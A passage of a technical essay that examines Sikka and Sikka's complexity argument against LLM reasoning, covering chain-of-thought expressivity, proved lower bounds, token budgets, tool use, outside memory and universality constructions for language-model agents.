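For a problem in P, a polynomial number of steps is always enough. If a Turing machine solves a yes-or-no problem in n³ steps, the lowest complexity the Sikkas' theorem covers, a fixed-depth transformer can solve it with about n³ tokens. Each pass only has to find a few earlier tokens and apply a rule. For reachability, about n² tokens are enough, where n is the length of the prompt, and Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer may be enough. Matrix multiplication and shortest paths are also computable in polynomial time, so the Sikkas' first reason does not rule out a reasoning model computing them.

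The simulation is very inefficient. The small Llama model the Sikkas measured performs more than six billion operations per token, and here each token would do the work of one Turing machine step. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for polynomially many passes is probably intractable in practice. But the Sikkas' argument is about what a model cannot do in principle, so an inefficient construction is enough to refute it.

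The Sikkas have a better argument in their claim about the difficulty of a single step. Chain of thought helps only if the model can do each step in one pass, and a model can divide a task so badly that some steps are too hard for that. If a model working through a list of 1,000 shuffles writes down the arrangement after every shuffle, each step is easy, but if it does so only after every hundredth, it has to combine 100 shuffles in one pass. The six-layer transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained for *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* could combine only about 23. A model with more layers could handle larger blocks of shuffles, but if the blocks grow in proportion to the list, no fixed-depth transformer can handle them at every size unless TC0 = NC1.

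If a model tries to solve a task outside TC0 with a chain of only about log n tokens, at least one step must be too hard for it, however the work is divided.

Extra tokens also don't help if they contain no intermediate results. Li and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, prove something similar for a model with very limited access to what it has written. The model follows the original transformer design, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, and it has fixed precision and no information about positions. If such a model never stops writing, it eventually repeats one block of tokens forever, and no token occurs twice in that block. However long it writes, it can't determine whether its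 input has more a's than b's.

The Sikkas' objection is therefore valid for some chains of thought, but they use it to doubt reasoning models in general. With the simulation, every problem in P can be divided into easy steps. When a model divides such a problem badly, the failure is one of training, because its architecture allows a division that works.

### Whether training finds the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. In the early experiments, transformers did learn to use steps that researchers had written. Feng and colleagues trained them on worked solutions to arithmetic expressions, linear equations and two dynamic programming tasks. The models learned to produce complete solutions and also did well on inputs longer than those in training. Models that had to answer directly mostly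 stayed below 60% accuracy.

Li and colleagues found that chain of thought helps because models can read back their intermediate results, as the theory predicts. To test whether worked solutions help simply by providing more information to learn from, they trained some models to predict the intermediate results without reading them back. On shuffles of five objects, these models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. With chain of thought, even models with few layers learned the task.

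Huang and colleagues later proved that gradient descent can find a step-by-step procedure for shuffles. They believe this is the first such guarantee for a task outside TC0 (assuming TC0 differs from NC1). Their analysis also explains why the network learned to handle much longer lists of dial turns than of shuffles. Only one dial turn leads from a given position to another, but many shuffles send an object to the same place. The entries for these shuffles are similar, so they draw some of the attention away from the relevant one.

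Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and receives a reward for correct ones, without needing to be shown the steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analyse this for a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. The model must follow a path through a network of points, which it can't do without chain of thought. They prove that rewarding only the final answer leads the model to write out the path point by point, and that the method it learns also works on longer paths. This happens only if enough of the training examples are easy, with short paths. As the share of easy examples approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible, presumably because the untrained model almost never earns a reward.

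Some theories of expressivity also predict fairly well what models will learn. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers to run counter machine programs for tasks such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols and the test inputs up to 300. When the inputs represented each number by repeating a letter, so that counting was enough, accuracy stayed above 99% at every length. With binary numbers, accuracy was 100% if the model had the extra positional term the theory requires. Without it, accuracy on inputs of more than 100 symbols was below 1%.

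Brösamle and Eckstein tested a longer procedure by training small transformers to imitate a Sudoku solver that tries a digit and backtracks when it gets stuck. Some models wrote one unbroken chain of thought, while others summarised the state of the search after every 512 tokens. Six layers were enough for the models with summaries. Without summaries, a six-layer model did badly after training on chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Using eight layers fixed this, as their theory suggests, but changing from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles the solver could finish within 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each take one million to nine million tokens.

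Sudoku has a fixed size, so the solver's state always fits into a summary of the same length, and the model only has to repeat steps like those it has practised. Other searches are harder to learn from examples. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models failed to learn one for cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits. Fine-tuning on worked solutions taught the models to write an elimination step in the correct form, ending with a verdict, but when they solved puzzles on their own, the verdicts no longer followed from the logic of the step. Models with different architectures reached the same low accuracy, so architecture was at most part of the cause.

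## Listing every string: how many steps a task needs

Sikka and Sikka's second reason for doubting reasoning models is that their token budget is far smaller than many complex tasks require. A token budget is the number of tokens a model may generate on a task, and it depends on the context window, the output limit and the cost. Simulating a Turing machine doesn't answer this objection, because the simulation needs as many tokens as the program has steps. The Sikkas' first example, listing every string of a given length, is the simplest task that needs a lot of tokens.

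### A million strings

The task is to list all n^k strings of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and k = 20, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings. Each has 20 tokens, so the list is 20,971,520 tokens long, not counting separators.

A small transformer that writes the strings in counting order needs only one pass for each token, however long the list has become. It gets the next string by changing the last 0 to a 1 and every 1 after it to a 0. For example, 0100 follows 0011, and 0101 follows 0100. A token therefore changes only if every token after it in the old string is a 1, and an attention head can check this by searching those later tokens for a 0.

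The Sikkas again compare the task with the N²·d operations of a single pass, but the list takes a pass for every token. At 6.4 billion operations per token, the small Llama model would perform 134 quadrillion to write the whole list and at least twice as many for a list twice as long. Since the computation grows with the answer, the only obstacle is the answer's length. An ordinary computer must also write all 21 million symbols, though it does so much faster.

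The Sikkas say that an LLM cannot do "any variant" of this task either, and their example is the question of how many such strings there are. The answer is n^k, and a model can calculate it without listing anything. Repeated squaring reaches 2²⁰ in five multiplications:

2 × 2 = 4, 4 × 4 = 16, 16 × 2 = 32, 32 × 32 = 1,024, 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576

This method takes at most 2·log₂ k multiplications, and for k = 1,000 it takes 14. The answer has 302 digits, whereas the list would contain about 10³⁰¹ strings. The last multiplication is the longest. It squares a 151-digit number, which takes about 23,000 single-digit products by the schoolbook method.

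### What a model may write in late 2026

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists a context window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. The leading models have almost the same limits. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in the online software directory TrustList, gives OpenAI's model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt may fill 922,000, and a maximum output of 128,000. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one million and 128,000 for Anthropic's top general-access model. The chain of thought normally counts towards the output limit.

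Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 103 tokens per second, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price as $40 per million output tokens. The table applies these figures to lists of strings and to programs that take n³ steps, assuming one token per step as in the Turing machine simulation. It leaves out the cost of rereading text between answers.

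| Task | Tokens | Answers of maximum length | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List strings, k = 13 | 106,496 | 1 | 17 minutes | $4 |
| List strings, k = 20 | 21 million | 164 | 2.4 days | $839 |
| List strings, k = 30 | 32 billion | 251,659 | 9.9 years | $1.3 million |
| n³ steps, n = 50 | 125,000 | 1 | 20 minutes | $5 |
| n³ steps, n = 100 | 1 million | 8 | 2.7 hours | $40 |
| n³ steps, n = 1,000 | 1 billion | 7,813 | 112 days | $40,000 |

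For k = 20, the list is far too long for one answer, but a program could call the model repeatedly and give it the last string of the previous answer each time. The program could also divide the list into 256 parts, one for each way to fill the first eight places, with 4,096 strings in each part. Each part takes 81,920 tokens, which fit into a single answer and take 13 minutes to generate, and all 256 parts could run at once. Some existing jobs are larger than the whole list. For example, Artificial Analysis's own set of tests took 275 million output tokens from Fable 5.2, 13 times the length of the list.

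The cubic tasks are less practical. For n = 100, a million steps would fill the whole context window, leaving no room for the prompt. For n = 1,000, the model would take almost four months to do a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

But these figures are for direct simulation. A chain of thought designed for a particular task may be much shorter, so the table doesn't show how many tokens a cubic task needs.

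### Proved minimums

Proving that a budget is too small requires a lower bound that holds for every possible chain of thought. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved such bounds for four tasks. They assume unique hard attention, in which each head reads from only one position. They otherwise allow vectors of any length and a different transformer for each input length, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay bounded.

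| Task | Steps needed, at least in proportion to | Shortest chain they found |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | Write the parity so far after each bit |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | About N·log N steps, using the Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | N | Write the lower half of the numbers in order |
| Reachability with E one-way streets between V points | E·log V | Search outwards from the starting point |

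For reachability, E·log V is roughly the length of the prompt, because each street takes two binary numbers of about log₂ V digits.

Each head reads only one position, but which one it reads can depend on the whole input. A single head can therefore check whether N bits are all 1s without any chain of thought, by searching for a 0, even though every bit matters to the answer. Every bit matters to parity too, but that and the one-position limit aren't enough to prove that parity needs about N steps. A proof also has to allow for the way the input affects which position each head reads.

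Amiri and colleagues do so by fixing some of the input bits. If a fixed bit has a high enough attention score, a head will read it whatever the other bits are. They show that once a well-chosen fraction of the input is fixed, every vector in the network depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. Fixing a few more bits per token then determines the entire chain of thought.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the input has a million bits, the first round fixes 100,000 of them, and each token of the chain requires fixing another 50. A chain of 1,000 tokens then brings the total to 150,000 fixed bits, which determine the chain and therefore the answer. The other 850,000 bits are still free. Changing any one of them flips the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

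The method also gives a general result about properties that a program can check by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory. This type of transformer needs no chain of thought if the property is in AC0, and otherwise needs one whose length is at least proportional to the input's.

The multiplication result shows how much direct simulation can overestimate the number of steps a task needs. For two 1,000-digit binary numbers, the schoolbook method takes about a million steps, while N·log₂ N is about 10,000. The actual chain is longer than N·log₂ N by some constant factor.

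Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on shortened chains. For parity, with inputs of up to 500 bits, the models still succeeded when they wrote only about every third intermediate result. For the median, they sometimes failed when they skipped every second number. A lower bound proportional to N allows such shortening because it doesn't specify the constant factor.

These bounds don't carry over directly to softmax attention, since some softmax transformers can compute parity in one pass. Training rarely finds the weights to do this for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues cite earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, which explains that when every bit can change the answer, small changes to working weights ruin the result. It is an open question whether a more realistic transformer could learn much shorter chains for any of the four tasks. The bounds also concern the worst inputs of each length,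 so typical inputs may need fewer steps.

Even if the bounds hold in practice, a chain of thought about as long as the prompt usually fits within the output budget, except when the prompt is very long. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts 922,000 tokens but can output only 128,000 in one answer, so given a prompt of 922,000 bits, it couldn't write the running parity after every third bit.

### One long chain or many short ones

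A service that limits the length of each answer may still allow any number of answers. For the list of strings, 256 short chains are as good as one long one. Other tasks are harder to divide. Mirtaheri and colleagues call using many short chains parallel scaling and using one long chain sequential scaling, and they prove an exponential gap between the two in a simplified model of reasoning.

In this model, a chain of thought explores a network by naming one point at a time and receiving a list of its neighbours. Apart from the starting point, it can name only points from earlier lists. The task is again to determine which of two points is connected to the start. The network has two separate, identical pieces, each a row of about d intersections. Two routes lead from each intersection to the next, one with l links and the other with 2l, so the shortest path from end to end has about l·d links.

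Nothing at an intersection indicates which route is shorter. A chain that lists slightly more than 2·l·d points almost always reaches the right answer. A chain that lists noticeably fewer than 1.5·l·d points is hardly better than a coin flip, even if it lists more points than the shortest path requires, because it could succeed only by taking the shorter route unusually often.

For d = 200, the theorem implies that a chain of 2.4·l·d points is right at least 98% of the time, while a chain half as long is right at most 50.25% of the time. At 50.25% accuracy, a majority vote needs about 7,500 independent chains to be right two-thirds of the time. For d = 400, the corresponding number is over a billion.

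Unlike the proof for chains of constant length, this one doesn't depend on a conjecture about TC0, but it applies to transformers only if the simplified model describes them well. A transformer may be able to follow several links in one pass. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with a small transformer trained on the task and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. For both models, within some range of lengths, slightly shorter chains meant that many more chains were needed for the same accuracy. When they trained transformers on connectivity with reinforcement learning, the chains gradually grew longer.

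### Computing without writing tokens

Some designs do part of their reasoning without producing text, which researchers call latent thought. A looped transformer sends the vectors at all positions back through the same layers several times. Another design, Coconut, uses the final vector in place of the next token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares both with ordinary chain of thought.

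They represent a task as a network of small operations, much like a circuit. A chain of thought writes one result per token, as in the circuit simulation by Li and colleagues. Latent thought can carry out all the operations at the same depth in one round, so the number of rounds is proportional to the depth. For example, computing the parity of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 operations on pairs of bits, which form a tree of depth ten. A chain of thought therefore needs about 1,000 tokens, while latent thought needs about ten rounds.

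With logarithmic precision and vectors of polynomial length, (log n)^k rounds solve exactly the problems in TC^k, which is defined like TC0 except that the depth may grow with (log n)^k. The same number of chain-of-thought steps solves only problems in TC^(k−1). But the vectors in Xu and Sato's construction must be long enough to hold the results of many operations at once, and a looped transformer recomputes every position in each round. Chain of thought has the advantage that a model can choose its tokens at random. Xu and Sato show that this lets it estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which computing the exact number is intractable for deterministic latent thought.

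Hybrid models such as Qwen3-Next can also shorten the chain. They combine attention with recurrent layers, which update a running summary, or state, as they process the prompt from left to right. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, uses a task whose prompt contains n bits followed by a position j. The answer is yes if either bit j is 1 or the number of 1s is odd, but not both. For the bits 1011 and j = 2, the answer is yes because the second bit is 0 and the number of 1s is three, which is odd.

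A hybrid with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can do this without any chain of thought. The recurrent layer keeps track of the parity, and the attention layers look up bit j. If numbers have constant precision, a model with only attention needs a chain of thought whose length grows as a power of the prompt length. A model with only recurrent layers can't go back to the bits after it has read j, so it fails if its state holds fewer than n − 1 bits, however many tokens it writes. Steifer's bounds don't depend on a conjecture.

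So the number of tokens a task needs depends partly on the architecture. But neither latent thought nor a hybrid would shorten the list of strings, because the answer itself is 21 million tokens long.

### A window of fixed size

The simulation of a Turing machine assumes that the context can grow for as long as the machine runs, but real context windows have a fixed size. A model with a fixed window and no outside storage is formally a finite-state machine, meaning it has a fixed number of possible states and its next state depends only on the current one and any new input. The state here is the text in the window. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, there are about 10^5,107,210 possible texts of full length.

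No finite-state machine can check whether the brackets match in texts of every length, because at some depth of nesting it runs out of states to count the open brackets. Extra running time doesn't help. A laptop without outside storage is also a finite-state machine, but it can still check brackets in practice.

A context window of a million tokens holds about two megabytes, at about 17 bits per token. A table of the distances between 2,000 points has four million entries, so it wouldn't fit at one token per entry. But a fixed window doesn't limit how long the model can run if software removes old tokens as new ones arrive. Each string in the list depends only on the one before, so the model can write all 21 million tokens with a window that has room for just the instructions and two strings.

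### How far the theory supports the objection

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with t steps of chain of thought can solve only problems in TIME(n² + t²), where n is the input length. So if a task requires T steps on a Turing machine, and T is much larger than n², the model needs at least about √T tokens, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

For a task that requires n³ steps, that is n^1.5 tokens, or about 32,000 when n = 1,000. Simulating every step directly takes a billion tokens. A single answer can hold 32,000 tokens, but a billion is far beyond any current limit, and the theory doesn't determine how many tokens within that range a given cubic task needs. The Sikkas therefore can't infer from cubic complexity alone that the budget is too small.

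The Sikkas' argument is stronger for exponential tasks. If a task requires 2^n steps and n = 100, an LLM needs at least about 2⁵⁰ tokens, which Fable 5.2 would take some 350,000 years to write. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such tasks exist, and writing out a long list of strings is a simpler example. No practical budget would be enough, but an ordinary computer can't finish these tasks either.

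For tasks between these extremes, the objection depends on the size of the instance, the length of the shortest chain that a model can learn for it, and the budget. The Sikkas make the objection without giving any of these numbers for any task. The budget is the easiest of the three to change, since a developer or customer can raise it without altering the transformer.

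## Handing the work to tools and outside memory

An LLM agent doesn't have to spend tokens on every step of a task, because it can pass some of the work to other software. It does this with a tool call, which is text the model writes to run outside software such as a calculator, a search engine or an interpreter (a program that runs code). The result is then added to the model's input. Sikka and Sikka say their theorem covers LLM-based agents, so it has to hold for models with such help.

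### Oracles and storage

Theorists often model a tool as an oracle. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can write a question on a separate tape and receive the answer in one step, however hard the question is. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses the oracle to represent search results, sensor readings, the output of other programs or human judgement. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2026) describe tool use as an exchange of text in *To Infinity and Beyond*. The model writes a command between two special markers, the tool carries it out, and the software appends the result to the model's context. The tool may have a memory that lasts from one call to the next.

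Outside memory can matter more than the answers tools return. A model with a fixed context window and no outside storage is a finite-state machine, so it can't check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long texts. With a counter stored elsewhere, it can read the text one bracket at a time, adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing one. The brackets match if the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero. The model needs only a few rules, because the counter holds the one quantity that can grow without limit.

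A Turing machine has the same design, with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any program written on their tape. Anything that can reliably apply a universal machine's rules and can read and write unlimited storage can therefore compute whatever a computer can.

A tool with limited memory doesn't have this effect. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) proves that if the model, the tool and the connection between them are all finite-state machines, a larger finite-state machine can do the same job without a tool. If the model has 1,000 states and the tool has 50, the larger machine needs about 50,000, one for each combination.

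According to *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, but not how many it can look up in outside storage.

### A language model as the processor

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) built a universal machine around an existing model, Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM. He ran the model in a loop with a dictionary, a data structure that stores values under names. In each cycle, a short program fetches a prompt from the dictionary, fills in the stored values that the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. The program then searches the reply for instructions to change stored values and carries them out.

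The system simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. Each state has its own prompt, which contains an if-then statement for the model to evaluate. Suppose the machine is in state A and its head is on cell 42, which contains a 0. The rule for this case is to write 0, move right and switch to state B. The program inserts the 0 from cell 42 into the prompt for state A. The model outputs instructions to use the prompt for B next, write 0 to cell 42 and increase the position by 1.

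With 15 states and two symbols there are 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans made it choose the most probable token each time, so that the same prompt would always produce the same reply. He then tried all 29 prompts and got the right reply to each. This check covers computations of any length, because every cycle uses one of those 29 prompts.

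Most earlier proofs of universality choose suitable weights, whereas this one uses weights that came from training. But the model does so little that a table with 29 rows could replace it, since the dictionary stores the tape and the program finds the right cell. Even so, in 2023 Schuurmans couldn't get the model to evaluate if-then-else statements reliably, and some other models he tried failed altogether.

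Qiao and colleagues give a general construction for agents. One transformer determines whether to continue, another carries out the next step, and four simple tools, the same for every Turing machine, pass text between the transformers and the memory. The agent needs at most t + 1 cycles to simulate t steps, and the length of each transformer's reply is about the logarithm of the number of states.

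They also explain why a single transformer has trouble with very long inputs. Changing one token other than the last in an input of N tokens changes the output of a transformer with L layers by at most a constant times (ln N)^(L−1)/N. For large N this is close to zero, so the model's outputs for the two inputs are nearly the same, even if the correct answers differ. An agent can avoid the problem by giving the model one short piece of the task at a time.

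### Universality by generation alone

Schuurmans later saw the program that searched the replies as a weakness, because it did some of the computing. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed it and used only the text generated by their model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001.

The method relies on a Lag system, a type of machine that Hao Wang described in 1963. At each step, the machine reads the first few symbols of a string, finds the rule for them, appends that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. For example, if the string is xyz and the rule for xy is to output x, the string becomes yzx. Data circulates through the string, and the machine can change a symbol each time that symbol reaches the front.

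Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same 15-state Turing machine into a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time and has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Their system prompt contains all the rules, and on each call the model also receives the two symbols at the front of the string. As before, they made the model deterministic and tested every case, and the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Sixteen rules output two symbols instead of one. Without them, the string could never get longer and the system wouldn't be universal.

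The result requires an unusual way of generating text. The software adds the output to the end of a string that may be far longer than the context window, rather than directly after the text the model has just read, as a chatbot does. The string therefore serves as outside storage, although no other program interprets it.

The simulation is also extremely slow. If the string has n symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one cell to the left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes at least n(n − 1)² + 3n. For a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 calls and a move to the right takes at least 980,400.

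Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the system to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols, and found a prompt with which Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct applies all the rules. They did the same with small networks that had random weights, by training two other networks, one to translate the symbols into inputs and one to translate the outputs back. They left the random networks untrained, which shows how little a model needs for universal computation.

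Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that researchers can't justifiably blame language models' failures on inherent computational limits, because some prompt exists for every computable behaviour. This is true in principle for a model in such a loop with unlimited time and storage, but not for one that has to answer within a token budget, since the prompt that works may need far more calls than the budget allows. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that computational complexity limits what users can get from a model in practice.

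### What tool calls add and what they cost

*Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles* (Tiwari, Nalli and Deshpande, 2026) studies how much tool calls add to what a transformer can do. It treats each tool as an oracle and compares transformers that can call one with transformers whose number of layers grows with log n. It finds that the transformers with tools are strictly more powerful under similar limits on resources, though some of the separations depend on conjectures.

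They also show how little a transformer has to compute between calls. Suppose a tool can determine whether an airline can schedule its crews for at most a given cost, and the lowest possible cost is a whole number of dollars up to a million. The model first uses the tool to check $500,000. If a schedule is possible at that cost, it checks $250,000 next, and if not, $750,000. Each call halves the range, so 20 calls are enough to find the lowest cost. In general, if the largest possible value is B, the number of calls is proportional to log B, and a softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers can choose the value to check in each one. But the tool does the hard computation, and counting each call as one step ignores the tool's running time.

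Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, study the resources needed to run an agent. They define a Language Model Agent Machine as a model, a controller, a context of at most C blocks of information, a memory of at most S blocks, tools, and verifiers that check results. Every block must come from the input, a fixed list of constants, or a model or tool call that the theory counts. The controller can move and copy blocks but can't create them, so it can't do the model's work uncounted.

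Their first theorem relates traffic between the context and the memory to the red-blue pebble game, which computer scientists have used since 1981 to study fast and slow computer memory. An agent can carry out a computation with a given number of calls and transfers exactly when a player can win the corresponding game with the same number of moves. A red pebble marks a result in the context, and a blue one marks a result in the memory. Known lower bounds for the game therefore apply to agents. For example, filling in an n-by-n grid whose entries depend on their neighbours takes a number of transfers proportional to n²/C, if C is between 3 and n.

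The type of memory matters too. Suppose each entry in a table of a million contains the number of another entry, and an agent has to follow 1,000 of these links. If it can go straight to any entry, it needs 1,000 reads. If it has to move along the table one entry at a time and reads only the entries that the links lead to, it makes at least 11.7 million moves on average. Storage can also save the agent from repeating work. In another of their tasks, the agent has to reuse n earlier results in a scrambled order. The number of model calls grows with n² if the context and memory have a fixed size, but only with n if the memory can hold all the results.

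Zhao and colleagues also calculate how often an agent should check its work. If each step fails with probability ε and a perfect check costs as much as c model calls, then checking after every k of n steps, and redoing the last k if the check fails, has an average cost of

(n/k)·(k + c)·(1 − ε)^(−k).

They tested this formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on 16-digit numbers. The model got about 4.9% of the steps wrong, so it had about a 45% chance of finishing a chain without an error. With c = 1, the formula predicts average work equivalent to about 34 calls if the agent checks every step, 24 if it checks every fourth step and 38 if it checks only at the end. The measured figure with a check every fourth step was 24.2. An ordinary program did the checking.

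### Several contexts instead of one

An agent can also use a language model as a tool. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, analyse a model that can call itself to solve a smaller task. The software sets the current context aside and starts a new one that contains only the smaller task. After the model has solved it, the software discards the working and adds only the answer to the original context. The model can make further calls while working on the smaller task.

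Yang and colleagues prove that if S is at least the length of the input, contexts with a length proportional to S are enough for any computation that takes 2^(O(S)) steps. The model works out parts of the computation as it needs them instead of storing the whole thing. For example, to find what cell 7 of a Turing machine's tape contains after step 100, it can first find what cells 6, 7 and 8 contain after step 99. Each of these subproblems needs a context with only the original input, a cell number and a step number. For a computation of a trillion steps, the cell and step numbers each have about 40 binary digits.

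The contexts put aside still take up storage, and there can be as many of them as there are steps. The model may also generate the same question many times unless the software saves the answers. If each question leads to three more, going back 20 steps produces 3.5 billion questions.

Methods that keep everything in one context, such as periodic summaries, can solve only problems that need memory proportional to S. Yang and colleagues say that recursion is strictly more powerful. A full proof of this would also prove that L differs from P, which is still an open question, so the advantage depends on an unproven assumption, as the limits based on TC0 do. They also show that no agent in a broad class, including agents that use tools and other models, can do more than the recursive model with contexts of the same size.

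*Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) shows how to compute the output of a large transformer that reads N tokens by calling small transformers that each read far fewer, typically about √N. For a million tokens, each call would read about 1,000.

### A billion multiplications in four lines of code

Suppose a user asks an agent to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. The schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. The matrices have two million entries between them, so at one token per entry they don't even fit into a context window of about a million tokens. But if they are in files, the model can write this Python program:

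```
import numpy as np
A = np.load("a.npy")
B = np.load("b.npy")
np.save("c.npy", A @ B)
```

The program loads the matrices, multiplies them (@ means matrix multiplication) and saves the product. The table compares this program with writing one token per multiplication, at the speed and price of Claude Fable 5.2.

| | Writing each step | Running code |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 billion | About 50 |
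| Time | 112 days | About a second |
| Price of the tokens | $40,000 | $0.002 |

The code is the same for matrices of any size, so the number of tokens stays constant while the work grows with n³. If the prompt has 100 tokens and d = 3,072, the Sikkas' threshold of N²·d is about 31 million operations. Here the schoolbook method really does exceed the threshold, more than thirtyfold, and the agent can still complete the task. (Theorem 1 itself doesn't cover this prompt, since n is larger than N, but a longer prompt wouldn't stop the code from working.)

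The model still has to write the right code. If it writes A * B instead of A @ B, Python multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices. The result has the right size and raises no error, but it isn't the matrix product. The model also has to put the matrices in the right order and check how their entries are stored. If they are stored as 8-bit whole numbers, large results wrap around to wrong values without warning. The model then has to read the result correctly. By default, Python prints only the corners of a large matrix, so a model that needs the entry in row 500 and column 500 has to print that entry separately.

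Such errors do occur. In a test by Qiao and colleagues, an agent built on GLM4.5-air evaluated 1,300 arithmetic expressions one operation at a time and got 216 wrong. In 90 of these cases a reply was cut off or had the wrong format, in 60 the model chose the wrong operation, and in 66 it made a mistake in the arithmetic. Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs* reports that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the reasoning worse, because models often relied on a tool's output instead of reasoning.

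An agent can catch some of these errors with little computation. To check whether C is the product of A and B, a program can pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare C·r with A·(B·r). This takes three million multiplications instead of a billion. If C is wrong, each comparison has at least a 50% chance of revealing it, so 20 comparisons, each with a new r, miss the error less than once in a million times. The Sikkas claim that checking a solution to a cubic problem would in general take at least cubic time, but this check takes only about n² operations. It doesn't establish whether the user wanted this product.

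### Whether the claim about agents survives

Theorem 1 is about "an LLM-based agent", but its proof limits only the model's operations. Before stating the theorem, Sikka and Sikka assert that all of an agent's operations fall within N²·d, without explaining why this would include the operations of an interpreter or a database. They define agents as systems that carry out tasks using an LLM, so an agent that runs code counts.

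The Sikkas write in their discussion section that the paper is about individual LLMs and that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". They also mention composite systems and "rigorous approaches" as ways to reduce the limitations. One of their examples is AlphaGeometry2, in which a language model works with a program that makes logical deductions about geometry. Vishal Sikka made the same point to Wired when he spoke about the components around an LLM.

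Given this concession, the claim about agents fails. If "agent" includes the software around the model, the theorem is false, and the matrix program is a counterexample. If it means only the model, the theorem adds nothing to the claim about LLMs, and the proof fails for LLMs that may write more than one token. The claim would hold for an agent that calls its model for a single token and has no tool that computes anything, but nobody builds such agents.

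The Sikkas could reply, correctly, that the interpreter did the multiplying in the matrix example, not the LLM. There is some evidence that models depend heavily on such help. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models that had been solving a task by running code got at most 0.4% of the next steps right once they could no longer run it. But someone who gives an agent a task usually cares whether it gets done, not which component did it. The Sikkas' advice to take extreme care with LLMs where accuracy matters may still be sound, because models do make mistakes in calling tools. Experiments are needed to find out how often, since complexity theory can't settle that.

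### What tools can't do

Some problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve them in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can always answer this correctly. An agent and its tools are programs, so the proof applies to them too. A theorist can assume a machine has an oracle that solves the halting problem, but no software can be that oracle.

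Other problems are solvable but take too long. A tool can greatly increase the size of the tasks an agent can handle. Listing all strings of 30 zeros and ones would take Claude Fable 5.2 almost ten years, while a short program can write them to a disk in minutes. For strings of length 100, a computer that lists a billion strings per second would need about 40 trillion years. Large cases of any task that provably requires exponentially many steps are also impractical, even with tools, because the model and its tools together have to carry out all the steps.

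The Sikkas also mention the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any exponential. A model can easily write the few lines of code that define it. In the usual two-argument version, the value for 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and a computer can calculate it with a suitable method. The value for 4 and 3 has so many digits that their count is itself a 19,728-digit number, so no computer could ever print the value in full.

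## Checking a travelling salesperson's route

Sikka and Sikka argue that using a second agent to check the first one's work will generally fail too. Suppose agent A₁ solves a problem of cubic complexity or higher and agent A₂ has to confirm the solution. They say A₂, like any other LLM, is limited to N²·d operations, but confirming the solution would in general take at least cubic time. They add that checking is often harder than the task itself.

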